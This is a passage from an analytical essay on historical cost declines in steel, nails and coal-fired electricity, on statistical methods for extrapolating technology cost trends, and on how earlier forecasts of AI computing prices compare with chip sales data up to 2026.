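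Prices have swung even more widely since. The producer price index for iron and steel, set at 100 in 1982, rose from 157 in March 2016 to 450 in December 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Commodity Data*. By August 2025 it was 322, according to FRED's *Producer Price Index by Commodity*. Consumer prices rose about 3.4-fold between 1982 and 2025, so the real price of steel hardly changed. Other starting dates give a slow decline. FRED's *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Manufacturing* implies that the prices charged by iron and steel mills rose 69% from 1987 to 2017, while consumer prices rose 116%, a real fall of 0.8% a year.

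### What remains in the cost of steel

The cost of a tonne of steel includes ore, energy, labour and capital, none of which can fall to zero. Nails illustrate this well because they have changed so little. Sichel (2021), in *The Price of Nails since 1695*, calculates that a worker could once forge one nail a minute and can now tend machines that make about 3,500 a minute. Yet the real price of a nail fell only about tenfold between the late 1700s and the mid-twentieth century, including a fall of 1.6% a year from 1792 to 1930, and it has risen since.

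The cost shares explain most of this gap. Materials made up about 36% of the cost of nails in 1790, half in 1870 and around 40% in recent decades. If the metal in each nail had kept its 1790 cost, the price could have fallen at most 2.8-fold, however fast the machines became. The tenfold fall also required cheaper metal, and the real price of metal rose again after about 1950. Labour's share fell only from 34% in 1790 to about 30% in 2018, because wages rose as each worker made more nails. Capital's share rose from under 4% to about 15%. Sichel considers these shares the weakest part of the analysis, since the early ones come from a handful of firms, but moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

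The energy needed to make steel from iron ore has a physical minimum. Most iron ore is iron oxide, and by standard chemical data it takes at least 6.6 gigajoules to separate a tonne of iron from its oxygen. *Moore's Curse*, by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil in IEEE Spectrum, gives the energy needed per tonne of steel as about 50 gigajoules in 1950 and less than 20 in 2010. The industry has therefore gone from more than seven times the minimum to about three times. At the past rate of 1.7% a year, reaching the minimum would take about 65 years, and no improvement in furnaces could reduce the energy below it.

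Making steel from scrap avoids this minimum because the iron in scrap has already lost its oxygen. In theory, melting a tonne of scrap takes only about 1.3 gigajoules. Smil's average covers steel made from both scrap and ore, so steel made from ore is probably somewhat further from its own minimum than the factor of three suggests.

### How electricity became cheap

Hirsh and Sovacool report in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* that American households paid 544 cents for a kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970, both in 2004 dollars. The price fell 54-fold over those 78 years, an average of 5% a year.

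Larger machines were one reason the price of electricity fell. A steam pipe with three times the circumference carries nine times as much steam but needs only about three times as much metal. One large turbine also needs fewer staff than several small ones. Chicago's electricity company installed a 5-megawatt turbine in 1905 and a 208-megawatt one in 1929. By 1965 the largest American units produced 1,000 megawatts.

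Power plants also generated more electricity from each unit of fuel. New alloys allowed engineers to build turbines that ran on hotter, higher-pressure steam and turned more of the fuel's heat into motion. Thomas Edison's first power station, which opened in 1882, converted 2.5% of the energy in its fuel into electricity. By the 1960s the average plant converted about 33% and the best about 40%.

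Finally, companies used their plants for more hours. Early demand came mostly from lighting, which left machines idle for much of the day. Household appliances and electric motors later added demand during those hours. A plant that produces twice as much electricity in a year has half the capital cost per kilowatt-hour, just as higher utilisation lowers the hardware cost of a FLOP.

McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, measured how much each of these changes contributed. They studied American coal plants from 1882 to 2006 and divided the cost of a kilowatt-hour into operation, fuel and capital:

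**Cost per kWh = O + (C + T) / (ρ × η) + B × a / (8,760 × g)**

O is the cost of operation and maintenance. C is the price of a ton of coal at the mine, T is the cost of transporting it, ρ is the energy in a ton, and η is the plant's efficiency. B is the construction cost per kilowatt of capacity, and a is the fraction of that cost that the owner repays each year with interest. The capacity factor, g, is the plant's output as a fraction of what it could produce at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year. The equation is similar to the identity for a FLOP, with one term for the cost of equipment spread over its use and another for energy.

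In 2006 dollars, the cost fell from about 30 cents in 1902 to 3 cents in 1970, then rose to nearly 5 cents in 2006. The table shows how much each variable contributed to the fall and to the rise.

| Cause | Change 1902–1970, cents | Change 1970–2006, cents |
|---|---|---|
| Plant efficiency | −15.0 | 0.0 |
| Capacity factor | −7.0 | −0.1 |
| Construction cost | −3.4 | +1.5 |
| Operation and maintenance | −2.9 | +0.2 |
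| Coal transport | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Coal price at the mine | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Energy content of coal | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Interest rate | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | −27.2 | +1.8 |

More than half of the long decline in the cost of electricity came from efficiency, and another quarter from fuller use of plants. Construction cost per kilowatt fell 5.4-fold but accounts for only an eighth of the decline. McNerney and colleagues explain that this share is so small because the causes depend on one another. If plants had stayed as idle as they were in 1902, cheaper construction would have saved far more per kilowatt-hour. Similarly, a faster chip saves less on electricity if energy per operation has already fallen.

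### Did the technology stall?

The historian Richard Hirsh argues that the decline in electricity prices ended because the technology stopped improving. In *Fifteen years later*, Hirsh (2013) calls this "technological stasis" and blames the behaviour of managers, engineers and manufacturers as much as the hardware.

Problems with efficiency came first, as plants that reached 40% broke down often and managers who needed reliable supply went back to ordering less efficient ones. Problems with size followed in the late 1960s and the 1970s, when units above about 1,000 megawatts suffered from distorted turbine blades and faulty furnaces, and utilities returned to smaller designs. When fuel prices jumped in 1973, Hirsh argues, the industry no longer had any technical gains to offset the increase.

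The dates support the argument, since average efficiency levelled off around 1960, more than a decade before the oil crisis. Costs kept falling until 1970 because plants were still becoming cheaper to build and were running for more hours.

Physical limits partly explain why average plant efficiency stopped rising in the United States. The steam cycle in a typical plant can convert at most about 46% of the heat into work, and losses in the boiler, turbine and auxiliary equipment leave about 70% of that, or 32%. Raising the temperature further would have gained little. However, average efficiency kept rising in Europe and Japan after it had stopped in the United States, so something else must have contributed. McNerney and colleagues suggest that the fuel American utilities could still save was worth less than the extra construction needed to save it.

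Electricity from coal became 131% more expensive between 1968 and 1978. Higher coal prices alone would have raised the cost of that electricity by 64%, about half of the increase. Continued technical progress would have offset only part of the rise. The industry raised efficiency by about 3% a year over its first 80 years. Another decade at that pace would have taken the average plant from 33% to about 44% efficiency and cut the fuel needed per kilowatt-hour by a quarter. If fuel made up a little over half of the cost in 1968, the saving would have been worth roughly 30 of the 131 percentage points. The lack of efficiency gains therefore left the industry exposed to higher coal prices but did not cause most of the increase in cost.

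Construction accounts for 88% of the lasting increase in the cost of coal-fired electricity. The cost of building a kilowatt of capacity doubled between 1970 and the late 1980s. Coal prices rose but later came back down, and from 1970 to 2006 they lowered the cost of electricity slightly.

**Regulation.** After the Clean Air Act of 1970, plants needed equipment to remove sulphur and other pollutants. Scrubbers added about 15% to the cost of a plant and cooling towers about 6%, which together explain only about a fifth of the doubling. Pollution rules also made plants more complicated and slower to build, but the economists Paul Joskow and Nancy Rose still found a large increase they could not explain.

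Hirsh's account helps here too. New units became much smaller after 1970, and by Joskow and Rose's estimate of economies of scale, that alone would have raised the construction cost per kilowatt by 41%. The figure is rough because their estimate varies widely with how they group the plants. Utilities also had reason to build smaller because demand was growing more slowly. Hirsh and Sovacool report that growth in electricity use dropped from 7% a year before 1973 to 2.4% over the next three decades, so a very large plant would have stood partly idle.

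Some people blamed economic regulation, since American utilities were monopolies with a nearly guaranteed income. By October 2000, 23 states had passed laws to open their electricity markets to competition, but prices often did not fall as expected. In California the wholesale price rose from about $24 per megawatt-hour before the reform to more than $300 in February 2001, then fell to between $30 and $35 a year later. Hirsh attributes the spike to short supply, expensive natural gas, a badly designed market and manipulation by traders. The cost of building and running a power station had barely changed, so it does not explain the spike, just as chipmaking costs do not explain the jump in chip rental prices in 2026.

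Hirsh's thesis explains well why the decline ended, and partly explains why plants became more expensive. Fuel prices explain the size of the jump in the 1970s. By 2006, construction costs were keeping electricity from coal more expensive than in 1970.

### Coal's floor

McNerney and colleagues also asked what would happen if construction costs started falling again. Their answer depends on the difference between a commodity and a technology. People can make a technology cheaper by learning to build it better. The price of a commodity such as coal depends more on trading, and traders would exploit any predictable fall by selling before it happened. In theory, coal prices should therefore follow a random walk, in which past prices do not help predict whether the next change will be up or down.

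They tested whether coal prices follow a random walk by regressing the logarithm of each year's price on that of the year before. The coefficient was 0.956 ± 0.053, which is consistent with the value of 1 expected for a random walk. They also found no trend in 130 years of real prices. Coal prices can still drift a long way, but their history gives no basis for planning on a decline.

Fuel and capital each made up a little under half of the cost of coal power in 2006. If building and running plants cost nothing apart from fuel, the total could fall only a little more than twofold. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) puts fuel's share at about 40%, which would allow a 2.5-fold fall. Raising average plant efficiency from 33% to 43% would cut fuel costs by only 23%. The industry can't repeat its earlier tenfold gain in efficiency, because that would require an efficiency above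 100%.

The cost of a technology can keep falling even when a commodity makes up most of it. Fuel was the largest part of the cost of coal power for most of the twentieth century, usually 50% to 65%, but the total still fell tenfold, which was possible because each kilowatt-hour needed less and less coal. McNerney and colleagues describe the fuel component as behaving like a technology while efficiency rose, and like a commodity once efficiency stopped rising. The price of coal set a floor on the cost only in the second period. By analogy, a large electricity share would not stop the cost of computation from falling unless energy per operation also stopped falling.

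### Solar power as a counterexample

The floor on the cost of coal power doesn't apply to all electricity. A solar panel burns no fuel, so nearly all its cost is in equipment and installation. Hirsh and Sovacool report that the cost of power from solar panels fell by about 70% between 1980 and 1995, or 7.7% a year, while coal power stayed well above its 1970 cost. Wind power was competitive by 2002, at less than 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

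Coal's price floor was not a limit on the price of electricity, but wind took more than 30 years to match it after coal power stopped getting cheaper. Congress helped by passing a law in 1978 that encouraged independent producers to generate power from new sources, though it did not foresee how much development would follow.

Some components of solar power's cost also fall slowly. The Wall Street Journal's *Tech Progress Is Slowing Down* (2023) reports that solar's cost per watt fell 55% between 2010 and 2015 but only 20% between 2015 and 2020, because none of the components is heading towards zero. The annual decline dropped from 15% to 4%. Summing the components gives this pattern when panels get cheaper faster than the equipment and labour needed to install them. Even so, the cost fell by almost two thirds in ten years, far more than the cost of coal power could have fallen, given the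 share that goes on fuel.

Rising raw material prices can also interrupt this kind of decline. Solar cells became more expensive in 2005 and 2006 because the price of silicon rose. The interruption was temporary because most of the cost of a cell comes from processing the silicon, and manufacturers could keep improving the processing.

### Smil's comparison and a reply

Smil's IEEE Spectrum article compares Moore's law with industries that supply food, energy, materials and transport. Most of them improve by 1.5% to 3% a year.

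| What improved | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Components on a chip | Moore's law | 46% |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% |
| Fuel economy of new US cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% |
| US corn yield | since 1950 | 2% |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 1900–2000 | 1.5% |
| Energy per tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% |

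Smil's 46% is a continuously compounded rate. It is equivalent to a doubling every 18 months, or growth of 59% from one year to the next, so the gap is even wider than it looks. Travel speed rose 25-fold from the ocean liners of 1900 to the airliners of 1958 and then almost stopped rising. Today's airliners are only a few percent faster.

He disputes the belief that Moore's law is typical and that batteries, medicine or farming will soon improve at a similar pace. He does not argue that chips must slow down to the pace of corn. An essay in American Affairs suggests that chips and corn have improved at such different rates because the digital revolution changed how people represent numbers. A transistor can shrink and still represent the same bit, but a smaller ear of corn contains less food.

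Such rates can mislead because, as Kressel writes for the OECD, established lines of innovation do reach diminishing returns, but a single measure misses innovations that come from elsewhere and restart progress. Several of Smil's own examples fit this pattern. Steam turbines improved by 1.5% a year, but the rate rises to 1.8% if they are compared with the plants of 2000 that combined a gas turbine with a steam boiler. Nintil's *No Great Technological Stagnation* likewise finds that power plant efficiency stagnated but may have recovered after the 1990s.

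Physical efficiency also understates how fast costs fell. The price of household electricity fell 5% a year while turbine efficiency improved 1.5%, because companies also built larger plants and used them more. Nordhaus found that the real cost of light fell about 3,400-fold between 1800 and 1992. Light per dollar therefore rose 4.3% a year, compared with Smil's 2.6% for light per watt. Both cost improvements are still around a tenth as fast as Moore's law, so the reply weakens Smil's numbers more than his conclusion.

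Smil has sometimes underestimated the speed of change. He predicted that natural gas would take one or two decades to overtake coal in American power generation, and Knowledge Problem's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* notes that it happened at the fast end of that range.

Smil's comparison matters for AI because AI companies are buying more from the slower industries. A data centre needs steel, concrete, transformers, generators and cooling equipment as well as chips. If power-related costs are 17% to 23% of the total, as estimated earlier, those costs are more likely to improve at his 1.5% to 3% a year than at the rate of chips, unless chips need less power per operation.

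### How far the analogies carry over

The cost of computing has fallen far more than the price of steel or electricity. Nordhaus's figures imply that it fell at least 2 trillion-fold in real terms between 1850 and the early 2000s. Much of the difference comes from the physical nature of the units. A tonne of steel always contains about a tonne of iron and a kilowatt-hour is always 3.6 million joules, but the matter and energy needed for a FLOP are not fixed.

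| | Steel | Coal power | AI computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fall in cost or price | 2.5-fold, 1869–1889 | 10-fold, 1902–1970 | 2 trillion-fold, 1850–early 2000s (all computing) |
| What improvements reduced | Labour and fuel per tonne | Coal and equipment per kWh | Silicon, energy and bits per operation |
| Main raw material or energy input | Ore, about 14% of the price of rolled steel in 1890 | Coal, 40% to 50% of cost | Electricity, about 10% of cost |
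| Energy efficiency gain left before the physical limit | about 3-fold | about 1.4-fold for the usual steam cycle | about 130-fold at 16 bits |

The power industry began at 2.5% efficiency, so it could improve at most 40-fold, and it achieved about a third of that. Chips still have much more room to improve if Ho and colleagues' central estimate is right. On this measure, computation today resembles electricity in its early decades more than electricity in 1970. But the American power industry's average efficiency stopped rising below the level that individual plants had already reached, because reliability and cost mattered more than the theoretical limit. Chip designers could likewise stop improving efficiency well before they reach the physical limit.

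Raw materials are also a much smaller part of the cost of computation, since buyers pay mostly for manufacturing, memory and profit margins. Memory is an intermediate case. It improves like a technology, but ordinary DRAM is also a standard product whose price depends on how much capacity the industry has built. Its price will probably swing as coal's did, but the flat long-run trend assumed for coal may not apply.

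Changes in quality complicate all three histories. Steel rails lasted at least eight times as long as iron ones, so the price per tonne understates what railways gained. A kilowatt-hour in 2006 did the same work as one in 1970 but generating it caused less pollution, so some of the added cost paid for a benefit that kilowatt-hours don't measure. Around 1890, nail buyers switched from cut nails to wire nails, which cost more per pound and held only about half as firmly. But a pound contained 150 wire nails instead of 85 cut nails, and each wire nail was strong enough for most jobs. The move to shorter numbers in AI resembles this switch, because each operation costs less and does less but is good enough for some jobs.

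In these histories, prices fell for as long as most of a century and then stopped falling. They best support the view that a decline ends when an input with no downward price trend makes up much of the cost and producers can no longer use less of it. Coal power fits this well. Steel fits less well, because ore was a fairly small part of its price, and wages and energy contributed as much to keeping that price flat for a century. A substitute that doesn't need the input can escape the limit, as solar power did. Reversible circuits could do much the same for computation, but nobody sells AI chips that use them.

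The price histories of steel and electricity can't show when the decline in computing costs will end. In 1970, an analyst who extrapolated the previous 68 years would have expected electricity from coal to cost 0.9 cents in 2006, but it cost more than five times as much. The analyst would have had one useful warning: efficiency, the source of more than half the decline, had been flat for ten years. But an equally careful analyst in 1960 would have seen efficiency starting to stall and could have predicted the end of the decline a decade too early.

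For computation, the corresponding measure is operations per joule at a fixed number format, which is still growing, though more slowly than before. The price declines of steel and electricity are also famous for having ended, so they are weak evidence of how often such declines end. Estimating that frequency would require a large sample of technologies, including those whose costs kept falling.

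## Testing how well cost trends extrapolate

Several groups of researchers have collected cost records for dozens of technologies and checked how well simple rules would have predicted them. Most forecasts rely on one of two rules. One assumes that cost changes by the same percentage every year:

**cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)**

Here μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, which is negative when the cost falls. The rule generalises Moore's law, and researchers often call it by that name even for products unrelated to computing, such as beer.

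The other rule is the experience curve, or Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. It assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles:

**cost ∝ Z^ω**

Z is cumulative production and the exponent ω is negative. At ω = −0.32, each doubling lowers the cost by 20%.

### Why the two rules are hard to tell apart

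If experience itself lowers cost, buyers can speed up the decline by buying more, and the decline will slow once sales stop growing, whereas sales make no difference if cost depends only on time. Most records fit both rules about equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. When Z grows at a constant rate r, it is proportional to e^(rt), and the experience curve becomes cost ∝ e^(ωrt), so cost falls by a constant percentage each year, with μ = ωr.

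Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated μ, ω and r separately for 51 technologies and found that this relation held closely. The table converts some of their logarithmic rates into percentages.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Growth in cumulative production per year | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production |
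|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% |
| DRAM | 36% | 89% | 38% |
| Solar panels | 11% | 37% | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 5% |
| Milk | 2% | 0.7% | 83% |

An experience curve can be steep even if producers learned little from experience. In the data for milk, which track performance rather than cost, performance improved by 2% a year while output barely grew. With output growing so slowly, cumulative production would take about a century to double, so a century of slow improvement looks like the effect of a single doubling.

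Irregular production would help to separate the rules, but adding up all past output smooths out much of the irregularity. For DRAM, the standard deviation of yearly logarithmic growth was 0.25 for output and 0.13 for cumulative output.

Even a perfect fit would not prove that experience lowers cost. Lower prices also attract more buyers, which raises production and creates the same pattern with cause and effect reversed.

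### Forecasting the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six rules for forecasting cost, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies. Some rules related cost to a single variable, such as time, cumulative production or yearly production, and others combined two. The researchers tested each rule by hindcasting, which means fitting it to the data from before a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards.

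The experience curve produced the best forecasts, and assuming a constant yearly fall in cost did almost as well. A rule by Nordhaus combined time with cumulative production. Its extra variables let it fit noise in the past data, so it matched that data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

Some technologies were far more predictable than others, and these differences were about ten times as large as the differences between the leading rules. The experience curve had an advantage that real forecasters lack, because the test supplied the actual production figures for the years being forecast.

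One of their forecasts shows how fast the uncertainty grows. Applied to data up to 2009, the constant-rate rule predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test with a different statistical model and again found that the experience curve predicted costs only slightly better. When one rule predicted too large a fall in cost, the other usually did too. An earlier study by Alberth found that experience curves did far better, so the result depends partly on the data and method.

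### How forecast error grows

Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted to know how far off a constant-rate forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

**log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock**

The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. In this model, shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage makes a product 20% more expensive, the forecast price falls at the usual yearly rate from that higher level and does not return to the old trend line. That may be too pessimistic for temporary shocks such as the DRAM shortage of 2026, but it prevents a forecaster from assuming that every setback will reverse itself.

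To forecast, one starts from the latest cost and applies the average yearly change over the past m years. If K is known, the expected squared error of the logarithm of the cost τ years ahead is

**K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

The τ term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. If that estimate is wrong by 5 percentage points a year, the forecast is off by about 5% after one year, and the error in its logarithm is ten times as large after ten years. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the past record, m.

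Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is autocorrelation, meaning that one year's shock tends to be in the same direction as the last. Using longer records reduced the errors roughly as expected, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the longest record they show.

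### The interval for computing

The history of AI chip prices is too short to estimate the volatility K reliably, so a forecaster has to use an estimate from other technologies. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K was 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were more volatile, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of the cost. For price-performance growth of 33% a year, that relation also gives 0.24.

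The table applies the formula with K = 0.24 to two Epoch AI series. The longer one covers GPUs from 2006 to 2021, with growth of 33% a year. The shorter one covers AI chip sales over the 2.75 years from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. The random-walk model estimates drift from only the first and last values, so the shorter series has a drift of 40% a year rather than the fitted 49%, and quarterly figures do not improve the estimate over yearly ones.

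| Years ahead | Gain in price-performance, 15-year record | 90% interval | Gain in price-performance, 2.75-year record | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2-fold | 1.5 to 12 | 5.4-fold | 1.2 to 24 |
| 10 | 17-fold | 3.5 to 87 | 29-fold | 2 to 430 |
| 20 | 300-fold | 20 to 4,400 | 840-fold | 5 to 130,000 |

With the longer record, the ten-year interval corresponds to growth of 13% to 56% a year. With the shorter one, almost four fifths of the expected squared error at ten years comes from uncertainty about the drift. A record of 2.75 years is consistent with an underlying rate of 10% to 78% a year. Epoch AI's own interval of 36% to 66% is narrower, but it describes growth during those three years and isn't a forecast for the next ten.

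These intervals are probably too narrow. For the longer record, the ten-year interval would widen from 3.5–87 to about 2–150 if we assumed as much autocorrelation as Farmer and Lafond needed to match their forecast errors. It would widen less with the weaker autocorrelation that Lafond and colleagues used. With DRAM's volatility instead of the transistor's, and no autocorrelation, the interval would be about 1.4–220.

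The borrowed volatility is plausible for AI chips. The yearly gains of 23% and 91% in Epoch AI's sales data have a standard deviation of 0.31 on a natural log scale, but two years of gains are far too few to measure volatility.

### Technologies missing from the tests

Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of data. People are more likely to keep and publish such records for products that succeed. Lafond and colleagues warn that their own data has a strong sample bias, because much of it comes from earlier studies of experience curves.

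Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. These included crude oil, gas pipelines, and nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Dropping them makes sense for forecasting a technology that is already improving, as computing is. But it also makes the forecast errors weak evidence of how often an expected improvement fails to appear.

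The remaining sample does not much resemble the computer industry. By Farmer and Lafond's classification, 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals and four are hardware (transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes). Those four supply about a sixth of the 6,391 forecasts, while milk alone supplies about a fifth because its record is so long. Weighting each technology equally did not change Farmer and Lafond's results much.

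Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they stop just before the 1973 oil crisis. Many of these chemicals are made from oil, so a few more years of data might have contained several sharp breaks in trend.

The model does not represent the breaks in trend that occur in the sample, but the measured errors include their effects, and Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. However, most of the series cover 10 to 40 years, so tests on them will catch few declines that end as late as that of electricity, whose price fell for nearly eighty years before it stopped falling.

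The errors also have no consistent direction that a forecaster could correct for. Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than every method predicted, including expert judgement.

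An accurate forecast of one quantity can also hide the failure of a trend in another. The same review describes a forecast by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on CPUs from 1970 to 2014. Their forecast intervals covered all the data up to 2018, but chip buyers were already complaining that the cost per transistor had nearly stopped falling.

Finally, the random-walk model assigns some probability to any fall in cost, however large. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of an operation and its use per 16-bit operation can fall at most 130-fold, the total cost can fall at most 1,300-fold at today's electricity price, even if the hardware becomes free. Much of the upper part of the 20-year intervals may therefore be possible for the purchase price of speed but not for the full cost of computation. A forecaster who uses the purchase price to forecast the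 full cost should cut off the top of the interval.

### The research behind Moore's law

Cost can fall at a constant rate each year even as the research needed to sustain that rate grows. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the growth rate of transistor density by the amount of research that produced it. They measured research by the research spending of semiconductor companies and their suppliers, adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. Density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that rate took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Growth per researcher fell by about 7% a year.

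Someone who extrapolates Moore's law over time is therefore also assuming that research effort will keep growing. The finding does not imply that progress would stop if research stopped growing. Suppose that each advance makes the next one harder to the degree that Bloom and colleagues measured, and that research effort then stays constant. The growth rate declines gradually:

**growth rate after t years = initial rate / (1 + 0.068 × t)**

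Growth in density would slow from 42% a year to about 23% after ten years and 16% after twenty. Over the first decade, density would rise 14-fold instead of 33-fold. This serious loss would build up slowly enough that a forecaster could easily miss it in the first few years.

Some evidence favours time as the better variable. Lafond and colleagues cite a study by Magee and colleagues in which costs kept falling exponentially even where experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. One informal comparison found that calendar years fit transistor counts up to 2010 slightly better than cumulative investment did, but this is weak evidence because both grew so smoothly.

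### If spending on AI chips levelled off

Sales of AI chips have grown fast, but not at a steady rate. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips appear in the figures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% in one quarter of 2026 and that their combined computing power doubled.

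Price-performance growth of 40% to 50% a year would account for only part of the 2.5-fold annual increase. The rest implies that spending grew about 1.7-fold a year, which can't last for decades.

In *Slowdown After 2028*, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because their cost was growing 2.35-fold. At that pace a single system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought was probably impossible without a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stopped growing, computing power would increase only as fast as price-performance, at about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth he expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

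Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, questioned whether even the 1.4-fold growth would continue. If total spending on chips stopped growing, Nvidia's research budget would stop growing too, and Todd thought gains in hardware efficiency might then "drop to near zero".

Nesov replied that the trend was only a starting point for discussion, and that people had always found it hard to say what would keep Moore's law going, even while it continued. He added that new chip technology takes many years to develop, so the spending boom might still lower costs in the 2030s. Another commenter expected unusually large gains before 2030, as research on AI chips produced results and Nvidia's margin shrank.

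An experience curve fitted to the boom supports Todd's worry. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of all AI chips tripled in 2025. If price-performance grows 49% a year while that total triples, the cost of computing power falls by 22% each time the total doubles, which is close to the figure for solar panels. If yearly spending then stayed constant, each year's money would buy more computing power as chips improved, but the total would grow by a smaller percentage each year. On this curve, price-performance would rise only about 2.5-fold in ten years, compared with 54-fold if it kept growing 49% a year.

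The tests on many technologies can't show which forecast is better, because they include almost no cases in which production levelled off. Nagy and colleagues note that yearly production rarely fell in their data, and Lafond and colleagues kept only technologies whose production was growing. The two rules agreed in these tests, but that is no reason to expect them to agree after the boom.

The short history of AI chips does not fit the experience curve well, either. Sales grew fastest in 2023, when price-performance hardly improved, and price-performance then jumped after sales growth had slowed. This could be because research takes time to reach products, or because improvements arrive with new chip generations regardless of that year's sales.

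Todd's "near zero" also goes further than Bloom and colleagues' results suggest, because a constant research effort would still produce gains for decades. Research budgets don't have to follow revenue. Nvidia spends less than a tenth of its revenue on research, so if competition forced it to give up some profit, it could multiply that budget several times without selling more chips.

A levelling-off in AI spending would affect high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging much more than processors. Most of TSMC's advanced processor wafers go into phones and other products, whose sales could continue to fund much of the research on smaller transistors. Todd accepted that this was possible, though he expected AI to supply most of the growth in funding from now on. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging make up most of an AI chip's fabrication cost, and they have few customers outside AI,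 so their progress depends more heavily on continued AI spending.

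## Making a forecast and checking it against earlier ones

Tests on dozens of technologies show how large an error to expect in a forecast. A few people have forecast the price of AI computation, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to compare with prices up to 2026. Some predicted a rate of decline, and others predicted how many operations a dollar would buy in a given year. Rates are easier to score because the choice between rent, purchase price and owner's cost affects them less.

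### Four forecasts of the rate

In her 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for about 50 years and then level off. Until then, operations per dollar would grow 32% a year. This rate was a compromise between the recent trend and the faster long-term one. From 2008 to 2018 operations per dollar had doubled only every three to four years, which Cotra thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But faster growth had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware, so she did not want to extrapolate one slow decade over the next five. An adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a big improvement on the V100.

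In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett found the argument from the older trend weak and the one from the A100 even weaker. He expected the price to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits. He thought there was about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. A commenter replied that specialised chips, better networking and shorter number formats would make the price of AI computation fall faster than that of computation in general, perhaps for ten years.

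In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 98% chance that the total cost of an operation would fall at least tenfold within 20 years, and a 48% chance that it would fall at least a hundredfold.

The fourth forecast comes from a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was what the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor would be at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar calculated that the superforecasters' median answers for 2024 and 2050 implied that the price would halve every 4.1 years.

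Forecasts can be checked against Epoch AI's chip sales data, which show average performance per dollar rising 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Recalculating Epoch AI's quarterly figures with the GB300 at its 16-bit speed lowers the gain to 2.1-fold.

| Forecast | Price halves every | Implied gain over the same 2.75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2.5 years | 2.1-fold |
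| Barnett, 2022 | 3 to 4 years, or longer | 1.9-fold at most |
| Tournament median, 2022 | 4.1 years | 1.6-fold |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, hundredfold in 20 years | 3.0 years | 1.9-fold |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, tenfold in 20 years | 6.0 years | 1.4-fold |
| Actual, 16-bit | 2.6 years | 2.1-fold |
| Actual, bit-weighted | 2.0 years | 2.5-fold |

Cotra's rate fits best so far, and Barnett and the tournament's forecasters were too pessimistic. The commenter's reply explains much of the difference. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, operations per dollar grew only 5% a year from the P100 to the GB300, slower than even Barnett expected. Nearly all the faster progress came from hardware specialised for AI.

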